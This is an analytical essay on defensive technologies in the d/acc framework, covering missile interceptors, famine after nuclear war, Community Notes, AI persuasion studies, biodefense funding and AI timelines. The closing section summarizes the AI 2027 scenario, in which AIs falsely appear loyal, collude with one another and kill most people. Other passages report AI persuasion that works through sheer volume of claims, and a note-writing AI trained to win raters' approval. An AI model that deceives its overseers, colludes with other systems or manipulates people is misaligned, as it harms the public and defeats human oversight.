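where $R$ is the Earth's radius and $z$ is the share of the globe the satellites must cover. Take four North Korean missiles that burn for 100 seconds, a 30-second delay, and interceptors that travel 4 km per second. The reach is 280 km, $z$ is about 0.68, and $N$ comes to about 5,600, in line with their estimate of over 5,000. If the missiles burned for 190 seconds, about 1,100 satellites would do. North Korea may not be able to build such a fast-burning missile yet, but one that does would force the defender to buy five times as many satellites.

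An attacker can also overwhelm space-based interceptors by adding missiles. By CBO's figures, an eleventh missile fired from the same area would require about 780 more satellites, which would cost \$17 billion at CBO's average price of \$22 million each. If the missile cost \$100 million, the cost-exchange ratio would be about 170, twice that of shooting Patriots at Shaheds. An enemy could also attack the satellites. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study which found that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit, though the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study.

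General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects CBO's figure and estimates about \$185 billion through 2035. He also seems to be building a smaller system than the one CBO priced. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, the first stage would deter a strike on the country's leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state, mostly with equipment the military already owns. Guetlein told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats can't work in the long run. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CBO says the Pentagon has published too little to estimate the cost of the real plan, and that Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at CSIS, questions CBO's assumptions about the number and type of interceptors.

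A thin shield could still be worth having against one missile launched by accident. But neither CBO's design nor Guetlein's first stage would stop a full Russian attack, and CBO says that Russia or China could overwhelm its version with the forces they have now. (Such shields can also unsettle nuclear deterrence, which is why a 1972 treaty limited them until the United States withdrew in 2002.)

### Famine after a nuclear war

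If some warheads will always get through, it matters how survivors live afterwards. Buterin's claim that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains is partly testable. In the best-known study, published in *Nature Food* in 2022, Xia and colleagues modeled how soot from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the planet and cut harvests, fisheries and livestock. In their scenario of a war between the United States and Russia, about 360 million people die directly and more than five billion starve within two years. In their larger scenarios of a war between India and Pakistan, more than two billion starve.

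On these figures, hunger causes over 90% of the deaths in the larger war, so Buterin is right that blast and radiation would kill a minority. But the hunger comes mainly from cold and darkness, which cut calories from crops by about 90% in the worst years. No improvement in roads, power or communications would replace the lost food.

Supply chains matter more in a smaller war. In the study's mildest case, world crop calories fall by about 7% over the first five years, yet around 255 million people starve. The world feeds animals far more grain than would be lost, so in principle there would be enough food for everyone. But the model assumes that countries stop trading food, so many of these deaths come from a broken supply chain, as Buterin says.

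Scientists also disagree about the soot. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a limited war between India and Pakistan and concluded that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the world significantly. The famine researchers dispute how much fuel those simulated fires had. If Reisner's group is right, fewer people would starve from cold, and a larger share of the remaining deaths would come from losing fuel, fertilizer, clean water and medicine. Neither study estimates those deaths. The US Office of Technology Assessment considered them in 1979 and concluded that the effects it couldn't calculate were at least as important as those it could.

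### What people have built so far

Food reserves would not cover a multi-year loss of harvests. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts world cereal stocks at roughly 30% of a year's use, or less than four months' supply. Switzerland, Buterin's favorite example, has shelter places for its whole population and makes companies keep about three to four months of staples such as grain, sugar and cooking oil. Those stocks would cover a border closure but not several years without normal summers. Jehn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that seaweed farms in tropical seas could supply the equivalent of 45% of human food demand within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war, though nobody has tried expanding them that fast.

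Local electricity has spread faster, mostly because it is cheap. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember, as households and factories tried to escape high prices and an unreliable grid. But solar systems connected to a grid usually switch off when it fails, to protect the people repairing it. They keep running only if the owner has installed equipment that can disconnect the building from the grid, normally with a battery. A country's installed solar capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many homes would have light during a blackout.

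Satellite internet is the furthest along. Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites, so losing a hundred would hardly matter. But SpaceX runs them all, and in July 2025 a failure in its internal software took the network down around the world for about two and a half hours, including for Ukrainian troops. Starlink protects its users from broken cables but leaves them dependent on one company, which fits poorly with a program that aims for decentralization as much as defense.

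Medicine has the least independent production. In 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded a North Carolina factory that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in American hospitals, and some hospitals postponed operations. Africa imports about 99% of its vaccines, and the African Union aims to make 60% of them on the continent by 2040. The German company BioNTech has sent Rwanda vaccine factories built from containers. This is close to the local production Buterin wants, but the factories still need trained staff and imported ingredients.

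### Can a device be defensive?

Drones support Buterin's worry about who ends up using military technology. According to CBO, small electric drones were developed mainly as toys and as tools for inspecting buildings and crops, until both armies in Ukraine began attaching explosives to them. Russia got the Shahed drone from Iran. Ukraine's interceptors are now drawing interest abroad, and Euromaidan Press attributes this interest to the US-Israeli war with Iran. If the interceptors spread, they would help more countries protect their cities, but they would also help any invader who bought them protect its supply lines.

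A weapon's design doesn't settle whether it is defensive either. FPRI describes the Sting, one of Ukraine's best-known interceptors, as a "loitering munition/interceptor drone". A loitering munition, like the Lancet, circles until its operator picks a target, and the Sting's crew could presumably steer it into a truck. The word "interceptor" is even less reliable in orbit. When TWZ asked the US Space Force what a general had meant by rival interceptors in space, a spokesperson listed anti-satellite missiles and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm.

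Even a purely defensive system can help an aggressor. The physicists note that some people may value a limited missile defense because it would make a US first strike easier, since the defense would have to stop only the missiles that survived the strike.

Whether a device is defensive depends less on its name than on what its owner could do with it to someone who isn't attacking. A grain store or a mesh over a hangar can't hurt anyone, and solar panels with a battery are nearly as harmless. All of them stay in place, like the mountains Buterin admires. A Patriot battery can move forward with an army, and either side in a war can use Starlink to guide drones, as Ukraine found when Russian troops began using Starlink terminals. The distinction is still a matter of degree, because a full grain store also helps a government hold out in a war it started.

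This suggests that a funder should start with fixed and passive defenses. They also avoid the cost-exchange problem because they don't have to be fired at anything. Interceptors save lives in Kyiv every night, so it is hard to refuse to fund them on these grounds. But controlling where they go next requires export rules, which means trusting governments to decide who may defend themselves.

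## How well can people be defended against deception and manipulation?

Ukraine can count the drones it stops, but counting the lies that a defense stops is harder because people first have to agree on which statements are lies. Few people would dispute that criminals deceived an employee of the engineering firm Arup, who sent them about \$25 million in 2024 after a video call with AI-generated copies of senior colleagues. In arguments about politics or unsettled science, people often can't agree on what counts as a lie, and then the ratio of attack cost to defense cost has no agreed meaning.

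An authority could settle these disputes, but it might get them wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization called the claim that Covid is airborne misinformation and asked people to help stop it, and it was slow to accept that the claim was true. Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made in February 2021, then allowed them again in May. Strict enforcement would have hidden a true statement in the first case and a claim still in dispute in the second.

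Buterin therefore argues in *d/acc* for defenses that work whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Community Notes, the correction system on X, is the example researchers have studied most.

### How Community Notes scores a note

A contributor writes a short note explaining why a post is misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X says it shows the note to everyone if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper by researchers at Stanford and on X's notes team, give the formula that decides this:

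$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the rating that person $u$ is predicted to give note $n$, $\mu$ is the average rating across the system, $i_u$ is how much more generous the rater is than other raters, and $i_n$ is the note's own helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's leaning by the note's leaning, so it is positive when they match and negative when they are opposed.

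The software sets all these numbers together, without any labels for who is on the left or the right, so that the predictions come as close as possible to the ratings people gave. Two people who keep agreeing about notes end up on the same side of the scale, whatever the scale turns out to represent. Only $i_n$ counts toward publication, and it normally has to exceed 0.40.

Suppose the baseline is 0.4 and three people of average friendliness rate three notes. Ana and Ben have a leaning of 1, and Cem has a leaning of −1.

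| Ratings from Ana, Ben and Cem | Average rating | Note's leaning | Note's helpfulness | Shown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.35 | No |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.10 | No |

In the last row, Ana's rating is 0.4 + 0.1 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 and Cem's is 0.4 + 0.1 − (1 × 0.5) = 0. If a thousand more people like Ana marked that note helpful, its average rating would approach 1, but its helpfulness would stay at 0.1.

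If nobody like Cem rates the note, the ratings can't reveal whether Ana and Ben liked it because it is good or because it suits them. The software then relies on a penalty that it applies to large numbers. X's published guide has set the penalty on helpfulness five times as high as the penalty on leaning, so in this example 0.5 of the unexplained 0.6 goes to leaning and only 0.1 to helpfulness. (Three ratings would not be enough in practice. A note effectively needs ten.)

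The formula measures agreement between people who usually disagree, not accuracy. It could let through a mistake that both sides believe, and it will hide an accurate note that one side strongly dislikes. The notes that do appear seem reliable, at least on one topic. Allen and colleagues (2024) checked a sample about Covid vaccines and found 97% entirely accurate.

### Late notes

People share a post on X less once it has a Community Note. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from X's own notes team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that Slaughter and colleagues measured a 46% drop in reposts. The evidence on overall engagement is less clear. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) notes that one research group first reported a 61% cut in the spread of misleading posts, then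 found in a later analysis that notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation.

Delay could explain much of this. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that human-written notes that reached helpful status took a median of 5.9 hours to do so. Suppose a post gets half of its reposts in the first two hours, half of the remainder in the next two, and so on. After 5.9 hours it has 87% of its reposts, so a note that cuts later reposts by 46% prevents about 6% of the total. The same note after one hour would prevent about a third.

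Most notes never appear. Of the 1.85 million notes contributors had written by January 2025, 7.9% had helpful status, 4% had been marked unhelpful, and the other 88% still needed more ratings or wider agreement. Notes can also backfire. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review of the research, reports that they lead to angrier replies and can draw likes and followers to the accounts they correct.

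Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, and Meta ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States, which may weaken the notes. Borenstein and colleagues found that notes on claims already documented as misleading were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. Volunteers can check a video's date, but they may struggle to do an investigation that would take a reporter a week.

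### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting outside developers connect AI programs that propose notes, which human contributors still rate. Later that year eight AI accounts were writing 5 to 10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. By June 2026 a single program, built by X's notes team around the Grok models, was writing 52% of them. The daily number of notes shown has risen 86% since the change, according to Miller and colleagues.

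Humans and AI seem to cover different posts. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. The program was faster than other writers on 60% of the posts where both proposed a note. But it can work only on posts that users have flagged or questioned, and even in its largest feed, half of the posts were more than three hours old when they arrived. Li and Bakker's own AI writer was no faster than people, and its notes took a median of 7.4 hours to reach helpful status.

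Even with AI writing notes, very few posts on X get one. The program submitted notes on about 37,600 posts from its main feeds in four weeks, and about 9% of those posts ended up showing one of its notes. Since it writes about half of all the notes shown, X as a whole was probably showing roughly 250 new ones a day, on a platform where people publish hundreds of millions of posts. The shortage is now of people to rate notes, and 54% of the notes still waiting had fewer than ten ratings.

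The arrangement also tests Buterin's principle, because one company now runs the platform, the scoring software and the most productive writer. Indicator, a publication about online deception, complained in 2026 that X had delegated a project about human trust to bots and the few people who run them. In X's defense, the scoring code, the ratings and the writer's code are public, and X's writer has to use the same connection as everyone else's. Human writing was already concentrated too. Indicator had earlier reported that the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes in 2024.

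A bigger worry is that the developers trained the program on what raters had previously found helpful, so it should get better at winning their approval. That will make its notes more accurate only as long as raters can tell good notes from bad ones.

Raters can also cheat by coordinating their ratings. Selvam and colleagues estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold in the core formula, though X has other safeguards and has since added more. Simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) suggest that organized raters could suppress good notes of one political leaning without affecting the others. Organized raters have probably suppressed notes on a small scale. The Columbia Journalism Review described a Telegram channel owner who asked his more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down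 a note correcting one of his posts. The note lost its helpful status after about a day, although other raters could have been responsible.

### Prediction markets, provenance marks and scam filters

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, \$1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a 60% chance. People who trade on a false rumor lose money to people who know better, and nobody has to decide whom to believe. In Buterin's story set in 2042, the narrator starts to worry about a virus when market prices suggest a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases.

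Prediction markets have a good record on elections. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five US presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Small markets are easier to manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) made trades that moved the price in 817 markets on the site Manifold. The effect had partly faded after 60 days but was still detectable, and it was weaker in busier markets.

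Someone also has to decide the outcome of each bet, which will be hard for questions like who started a war. Even a question about clothing caused a dispute. In 2025 Polymarket users traded over \$200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers that many news outlets called a suit, but the token holders who settle the site's disputes voted that it wasn't one.

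Provenance marks record where a picture or video came from. Under C2PA, a standard that several camera and software companies support, a device or program attaches a signed history to the file, and anyone can check whether the file still matches it. Getting that history to viewers is difficult. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA history to eight platforms, and only YouTube disclosed anything about its origin, in the video's description.

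A watermark hidden in the pixels is harder to lose by accident. But Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can remove many invisible watermarks by adding noise to an image and having an AI model reconstruct it. Attackers can also use a generator that adds no mark. So a news agency can use provenance to prove that its photograph is genuine, but viewers can't infer much from a missing mark as long as most genuine pictures also lack one.

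Filtering assistants have the most encouraging test results. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 study participants. Of those who got emails written entirely by AI, 54% clicked a link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The researchers then asked AI models to spot suspicious emails, and the best model caught 97% with no false alarms.

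Filtering scams is harder in everyday use, partly because criminals can test their messages on the filter first. Genuine messages also far outnumber scams. If someone gets 1,000 messages a month and five are scams, a filter that catches 97% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages would flag about ten genuine messages and five scams. The user might soon start ignoring it. Whoever controls the filter also gains some power over what the user reads, which is probably why the assistant in Buterin's story is open-source and runs on the user's own device.

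### AI against expert persuaders

These defenses all deal with false posts, doctored pictures or fraudulent messages. An AI that changes people's minds in conversation is a different problem, and the one that matters most for Buterin's scenario of an AI that persuades people to trust it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated.

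The human persuaders included the winners of a four-round online persuasion contest and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses. Some later practiced against the AI that had beaten them, using a tool that showed what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI models moved people by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group, far more than any group of humans did.

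| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasion in both human and AI groups. Whether the claims were true hardly mattered, and people who had heard more inaccurate claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This is a problem for any defense that relies on the audience to catch errors, possibly including human ratings of AI-written notes, although raters can take their time and open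 the links.

The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute chat cost about £23 in wages, while the same chat with the model probably cost pennies.

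The participants were paid survey takers who agreed to chat with strangers, typically for 10 to 14 minutes. Few voters would chat that long with an unknown account, and people may trust a friend's short message more than a stranger's long one. The humans also had to type their messages live because the researchers had disabled pasting. The stakes were low, since giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than giving away a month's wages.

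The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders affected a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Fading should help most against campaigns that need to change minds permanently, though Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. Fading does little against a fraudster, who needs only one payment, or against an AI that needs one person to unlock a laboratory door.

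### Which defenses work against a persuasive AI?

Researchers have tested a few defenses. The cap on speed and length was designed to explain the AI's advantage, but a platform could impose a similar limit on accounts it suspects of being automated. In the experiment, the cap brought the AI down to the level of the coached debaters. The AI still had an effect of roughly ten points, and an attacker can run a million copies of it.

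Labels that identify AI-written messages look like a weaker defense. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. That finding also counts against relying on provenance marks to protect people from persuasion, since people can know that a machine wrote something and still find it just as persuasive.

Costello and colleagues (2026) tested two other defenses in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. GPT-4o could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as it could lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made its arguments for the conspiracies much less persuasive, and a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. Accuracy probably mattered more here than in the policy debates because it is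 hard to argue for a false theory with true facts, while both sides of a tax debate can draw on many.

Each remedy needs someone's cooperation. An accuracy rule works only if the person running the model wants it, so an attacker running his own model can leave it out. A corrective conversation works only if the deceived person agrees to have one. Community Notes can't help with private chats, because other people can't see them.

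Defenders may do better by limiting how many people an AI can reach. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Buterin's passport proofs would help limit reach without requiring anyone to judge what an account says. People could still rent out their verified accounts, but an attacker would have to pay for each one.

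## Could every domain be covered in time, and which lags furthest behind?

Wiblin's point that engineers can patch software but not bodies was part of a broader test for predicting which domains will be hardest to defend. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested asking whether machines are attacking other machines or people. He expected contests between machines to favor defense, or at least to be neutral. When machines attack people, the indirect methods that doctors rely on sometimes fail. Wiblin's example was HIV, which still has no vaccine more than 40 years after scientists identified it.

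Nobody can patch a mind either, so the test puts biological and information defense behind the other two domains.

Buterin replied that people can put machines between themselves and the attacker, as some cryptocurrency wallets already do. MetaMask blocks websites on a list of known scams. Rabby warns users who are about to send money to an unfamiliar address, and it simulates each transaction so they can see the result before signing. Users may be as gullible as ever, but scammers now have to get past software that programmers can update. Buterin wants AI assistants to do the same for everything people see online. He thinks this needs a new kind of business that depends on its users' long-term satisfaction, because the owners of ordinary apps often profit from exploiting users.

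An air filter does something similar for the lungs. Defenders can therefore sometimes protect a target by changing something in front of it instead of the target itself. But a wallet's maker can send an update to every user overnight, while ventilation systems have to be physically installed.

### Five measures

The table compares the domains on Wiblin's test and four other measures. Three of the spending figures come from outside estimates. The military figure, for 2024, is from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the information security figure, for 2025, is from the research firm Gartner. The pandemic preparedness figure is derived from a 2022 estimate by the World Health Organization and the World Bank.

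| Measure | Physical | Biological | Cyber | Information | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can defenders change the target? | Slowly (grids, buildings) | Hardly (bodies) | Quickly (programs) | Hardly (minds) | Biological and information |
| Time to deploy a new defense | Weeks for better drone tactics, years for a grid | About a year for a vaccine, decades for ventilation | Days for a company's own code, often over five months for open-source code | Days for an app update | Biological |
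| Share covered now | 83% of Russian drones in one November week | Almost nobody, against a new airborne disease | 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported | About 250 notes a day among hundreds of millions of X posts | Biological and information |
| Can defenders check that it works? | Yes, by counting | Partly, in laboratories and on ordinary diseases | Partly, by testing and proof | Only where people agree on what is false | Information |
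| Yearly spending | \$2.7 trillion | Roughly \$20 billion | \$213 billion | No good total, probably the least | Information |

Which domain lags furthest behind depends on the measure. Biological defense comes last on deployment time, and information defense comes last on checking and spending. The two are nearly tied on the other two measures. Cyber defense never comes last, and physical defense would do so only against a large nuclear strike, for which nobody has any defense.

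Some of these comparisons are rough. Military spending covers attack as well as defense, and most posts on X don't need a correction. But the gaps in spending are so large that better figures probably wouldn't change the ranking.

The measures also matter to different degrees. A pandemic can spread around the world in weeks, so the time needed to deploy a defense and the share of people it covers matter most. On that basis, biology lags furthest behind. Engineers know how to clean indoor air and manufacturers sell good respirators, but few people have either. In information defense, by contrast, there is little to deploy yet, because researchers have found nothing that reliably stops an AI from persuading someone in a private conversation.

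Others also put biology first. Moulange, who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, notes that the UK's recent Strategic Defence Review calls chemical and biological defense "the urgent and essential activity" among a few priorities for new research. In a later interview with Wiblin, he said AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biology while defensive technology got too little investment. He also thought people had worried too much about beginners and too little about other attackers. If he is right, the trial in which AI gave novices little help is less reassuring than it seems.

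### What full coverage would cost

Buterin estimates that basic protection against disease needs at most \$5 billion of government money. Air filters are the easiest part of that estimate to check. According to a 2018 government survey, American commercial buildings, including offices, schools and shops, have about 97 billion square feet of floor space. If a \$200 portable filter cleans the air in a 300-square-foot room five times an hour, covering all that space would take about 320 million filters and cost about \$65 billion, before electricity and replacement parts.

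Such a filter would cut the steady level of virus to a sixth in a room whose ventilation already changes the air once an hour. Clearing the air in a minute, as Buterin imagines, would take about twelve of these filters or a good ultraviolet lamp.

So \$5 billion would not cover American workplaces, let alone homes or other countries. It could pay for research, testing and a large stockpile of respirators. Buterin was talking about using government money to get technologies ready, so he may expect building owners to pay for the rest. The \$65 billion is about a third of the \$185 billion that the head of Golden Dome expects to spend on missile defense by 2035. A rich country could afford clean air in most of its shared buildings if it gave this the same priority as missile defense.

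Owners have little reason to buy the filters. Suppose a \$500 filter in a café prevents \$2,000 worth of illness, but only \$200 of that is sick leave among the staff. The other \$1,800 in benefits goes to customers and the people they would have infected. The owner loses \$300 by buying the filter, though everyone together gains \$1,500. Clean air is a public good, and Nielsen points out that safety and security are often undersupplied for the same reason. He thinks the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

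Moulange describes how GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then essentially shelved it in favor of a more profitable shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Tuberculosis mostly kills people in poor countries, while shingles affects older people in rich ones.

The same reasoning helps explain the spending row of the table. A company that suffers a break-in bears much of the loss, so it buys security. Voters have long paid for armies through taxes. But preventing an outbreak earns little money and few votes.

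### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

In its 2026 budget proposal, the US administration asked Congress to cut \$361 million, or about 36%, from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. It also asked Congress to cut \$100 million from Project BioShield, which buys the finished products, and to halve the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

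Meanwhile, AI companies were increasing their support for defenders, mostly in cyber defense. In April 2026 Anthropic committed up to \$100 million in model credits and \$4 million in donations to Project Glasswing. OpenAI has offered \$1 billion in credits. Credits cost the company that gives them less than their face value, and they help more with finding flaws than with the human work of fixing them. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced the largest commitment, \$25 billion, in October 2025. It covers curing diseases as well as making society more resilient to AI, so its contribution to defense is hard to predict.

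US government funding for information defense shrank. In December 2024 the State Department closed its Global Engagement Center, which had spent about \$61 million a year countering foreign propaganda, and in April 2025 it closed the successor office. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the center of censoring Americans. People who share Buterin's distrust of official judges of truth may not regret the closure, but the government did not replace the center with anything like Community Notes.

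Most of the new money in these examples went to cyber and missile defense, which were already ahead. Biology probably fell further behind them, at least in the United States.

Buterin's own largest contribution to biological defense was accidental. In 2021 the promoters of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, gave him a large share of the coins. He passed many of them to an Indian Covid relief fund, expecting it to raise \$25 million at most, but it raised \$470 million. Over half went to Covid relief and medical infrastructure in India, he told 80,000 Hours, and another part started Balvi, which funds open-source work on masks, air cleaning and early detection. The total was more than the cut the administration wanted to make at BARDA, but nobody can plan a defense around another such windfall.

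### Paying for things that nobody owns

In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes more regular ways to fund projects that help everyone. The oldest is quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up small donations. If person $i$ gives $c_i$, the project receives

$$F = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2.$$

If a hundred people each give \$1 to a project, it receives \$10,000, while a project with a single \$100 donor receives only \$100. The sponsor pays the difference between the donations and these totals, or less if its fund is too small. The formula favors projects with many donors, so it is better suited to a filter that gives a whole town a small benefit than to a gadget that gives one rich person a large one.

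A donor could cheat by splitting \$100 among a hundred fake accounts. The passport proofs that Buterin wants for websites would make this harder, so a cyber defense could protect the money for the other domains. A tougher problem is that projects the public sees tend to win, while those in the background, such as a small program that thousands of others rely on, may get nothing.

Quadratic funding also doesn't distinguish defensive projects from others. Buterin wrote in his first essay that a fully neutral version "would fund both sides of a war". He once proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many users hated the idea. A program that prioritizes protective technology would need somebody to choose which projects are eligible, which would give the chooser some of the central power that quadratic funding is meant to avoid.

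Retroactive funding pays for projects after they have proved useful. A small group of experts usually chooses the projects, which makes popularity matter less and friendship with the experts matter more. This should work well for someone who repairs a widely used program, because the experts can see the repair. It is harder to reward a filter that prevented an epidemic, because the experts can't observe what would have happened without it.

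Under deep funding, Buterin's newest idea, jurors answer easier questions than what a project is worth to humanity. They say which of two projects did more for a third, and by how much. He bases this on a well-known study in which people said they would pay about \$80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Suppose jurors decide that a sequencing program deserves 30% of the credit for a new vaccine, and that a data library deserves 10% of the credit for the program. If the vaccine earns \$1 million, the program's developers receive \$300,000 and pass \$30,000 of it to the library's developers.

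The jurors answer only a small random sample of the questions. Anyone can submit an AI model that answers all of them, and the system combines the models in whatever proportions best match the jurors' answers. This could direct money to neglected maintainers, but like the other two methods, it only divides money that someone has already given. Such schemes have handed out tens of millions of dollars so far, far short of the \$5 billion in his estimate.

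His proposed rules on legal liability could raise more. He suggests making the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks for a catastrophic attack partly responsible for the harm. A laboratory with hackable machines would then have a reason to pay for better security out of its own budget. (Varian's warning about strict liability applies here, since the victims would have less reason to protect themselves.)

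### How much time is there?

Even with enough money, defenders may not have enough time. The critics whose argument Buterin found most compelling expected AI as capable as people in about three years and superintelligence about three years later, which would be around 2031 counting from his January 2025 essay.

Buterin has expected slower progress. In July 2025 he cited a trend in which the length of tasks AI can do without help doubled about every seven months. If it continued, AI would be able to do tasks as long as a human career by the mid-2030s. The trend has sped up since then. The research group METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for a stricter version of this measure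 at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Going from 16 hours to an 80,000-hour career takes about 12 doublings, so at four months each, AI would get there around 2030.

That calculation extrapolates the trend far beyond what anyone has tested, and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But it illustrates the critics' worry, and defenders have to plan for the possibility that the calculation is right.

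Software could change a great deal by 2030, but buildings change more slowly. If ventilation equipment lasts 20 years and owners upgrade it only when it wears out, about 17% of it will be new after three and a half years. If the new equipment prevented nearly all transmission in those buildings, and they accounted for 17% of all transmission, it would cut the reproduction number of Buterin's plague from 18 to about 15. Plug-in filters and stockpiled respirators could arrive within a year or two, so they are the better purchase on a short timeline.

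An emergency can greatly speed up defensive work. Buterin writes that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, and developers produced Covid vaccines in under a year. He also thought in 2024 that the world could push defensive technology 50 times harder than it was. But governments usually enter wartime mode after an attack, when some of the damage is already permanent. Buterin also favors slowing AI development, partly to gain more time.

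### A head start for defenders

AI could help defenders prepare if they get each new ability before attackers do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why defenders might. As chips and training methods improve, training an AI to a given level gets cheaper, so more people can afford it (the access effect). But the same budget also buys a better model than before (the performance effect), so the companies that spend the most stay ahead and will probably be the first to discover dangerous abilities. They can use that lead to find software flaws, for example, before other people's weaker models can exploit them.

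The length of the head start depends on the attacker's budget. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over \$1,000 in 2017 and only \$5 in 2021. Suppose an ability that costs \$100 million to create gets cheaper at the same rate. A group with \$1 million could train its own version after about three and a half years, but a government or company with \$50 million would wait only six months. The head start ends at once if the leader publishes the model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) or a spy steals them.

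Pilz and colleagues list three things that can make the head start useless. The first is a domain that strongly favors attackers, and they name biotechnology as a likely example. A better model can't stop a virus unless someone turns its ideas into vaccines, filters or tests. The second is a small lead. When AI approaches the limit of what is possible at a task, it stops improving and followers catch up, although the leader can still run many more copies. The third is legal restrictions. An AI that defends a hospital's network may need legal permission to act without waiting for a person, and one that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

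Under these limits, cyber defense gains the most from a head start, information defense has the hardest legal problem, and biology gains the least unless the leaders share their models early with vaccine makers and laboratories. Moulange complains that the leaders often don't. He describes academics who went months without AI reasoning models because they didn't have the expensive subscriptions, and government departments whose IT systems can't adopt new tools quickly. He does credit Google DeepMind with giving trusted academic researchers early access to its biological tools.

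### The argument over AI 2027

Companies can hand their lead to defenders only if the leading AI is on the defenders' side. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that wrongly believes its AIs are loyal. In the worse of the two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a deal and build a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases.

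Buterin objected three months later that the scenario gives enormous powers to the leading AI but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they are. The scenario's chart shows cures for cancer and aging by 2029, even in the bad ending. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

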